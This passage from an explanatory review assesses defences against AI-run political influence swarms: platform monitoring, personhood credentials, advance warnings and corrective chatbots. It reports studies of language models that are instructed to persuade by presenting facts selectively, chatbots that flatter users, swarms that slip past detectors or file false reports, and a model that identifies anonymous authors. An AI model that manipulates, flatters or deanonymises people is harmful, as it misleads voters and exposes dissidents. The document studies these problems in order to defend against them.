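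Platforms would monitor their traffic continuously for patterns of coordination that are unlikely to arise by chance, and outsiders would audit the results. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. If a platform refuses, they suggest excluding it from advertising markets or app stores. Users could also switch on an "AI shield" that would label posts that probably came from a swarm and offer the option to hide them.

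An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would pool evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Of these ideas, it comes closest to replacing what a model's host can see of an operation, because it could connect accounts across several platforms. It still would not see the instructions an operator gives a private model.

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make manipulation harder to carry out and easier to discover, and accept that no defence will stop all of it. They also acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements can look coordinated, that governments could misuse the rules against opponents, and that a swarm could file false reports to get its critics hidden. An AI shield would make the same errors as the detector it relies on, including the political unevenness that Antonakaki and Ioannidis found.

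They also propose testing detectors against simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried something similar and got a misleading result. In their simulation, AI wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well as the campaign's, and every detector failed. The simulated ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as closely as real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. Real channels could also become more alike as more people let AI write their posts.

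### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024) as a way to tell who is real online. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design the credentials, describes three parties: an issuer, a user and a service such as a social network.

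The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who does not already have a credential, perhaps by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris. The user keeps the credential on a phone. When they open an account, the phone sends the network a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the user holds a valid credential without revealing their name. It can include a code that stays the same for that person on that network and differs on other networks, so the network can spot a second account without identifying its owner.

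This would hinder the landlords, who would need 40 people for their 40 accounts. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks put privacy at risk, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A network that required credentials would shut out people without documents, and people whose iris scans leaked could not change their irises.

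Withholding a name also protects people less than it used to. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never been made public, and it correctly named the author of 55 per cent of them from the text alone. Dissidents who have published a lot under their own names might also be identified from their writing, even if the credential hides their identity well.

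A credential also doesn't show who wrote a post. A landlord with a genuine one could paste in text from a private model, or pay strangers to lend their accounts. A large operation like the one against Sanae Takaichi could use its own staff's credentials. Credentials would limit how many accounts each person can run, which would constrain a small group more than an organisation with many staff or the money to hire them.

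### Warnings in advance

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that needs no cooperation from the sender. It told people that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing or other political questions with a model that tried to change their minds. Warnings given beforehand reduced the change in their views by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60), an average of about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

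In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. Knowing the side made no clear difference. This is encouraging because a school or public broadcaster can give the general warning without knowing anything about a particular campaign. The warning also did not clearly reduce people's trust in AI as a whole.

However, the conditions were favourable, because participants read the warning shortly before the conversation and knew they were talking to an AI. Someone warned at school would have to remember the warning months later, while arguing with what seemed to be a neighbour. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may start to ignore a disclosure they see often.

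*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. The more explicit labels made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but had limited effect on whether they followed its advice. People may find it harder to resist a chatbot that flatters them than one that opposes them, which would matter if a political chatbot began by agreeing with them.

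### AI that corrects false beliefs

Persuasive models can also undo false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. A later study of 554 people, described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found the same for COVID-19 conspiracy theories, with a larger reduction when people thought they were talking to a human. But in 2025, Boissin and colleagues found that it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to a human.

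A chatbot designed to correct false beliefs has the same trouble getting people's attention as a campaign's chatbot. Someone who believes a false story has little reason to seek out a correction, and the people who most distrust AI are the least likely to be persuaded by it. Warnings could make this worse if they also led people to resist accurate corrections. Orchinik and Rand did not test that, and they caution that their results on political opinions may not apply to factual beliefs.

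### Messages that are accurate but one-sided

Most of these defences do little when every statement in a message is true. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the burglary figures that left out nine districts. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages before showing them to anyone, so the 9.74-point effect came from one-sided arguments with no known falsehoods. The AI label did not reduce that effect.

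Warnings work better because they concern the persuader's motives rather than the truth of each claim. Disclosing the aim of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot halved its effect, even though it argued with facts and evidence. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which explicitly mentions selective information, helped both in experiments where the model used facts and in those where it appealed to emotion.

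But a warning only tells people to be careful. A voter who gives the burglary figures half as much weight still doesn't know about the other nine districts. If she treats every political message this way, she will also give half as much weight to a sound argument for repairing a dam. She needs the missing information, which could come from a rival candidate, a journalist or another chatbot she asks for the other side. She is unlikely to ask unless something makes her suspect the first message left something out.
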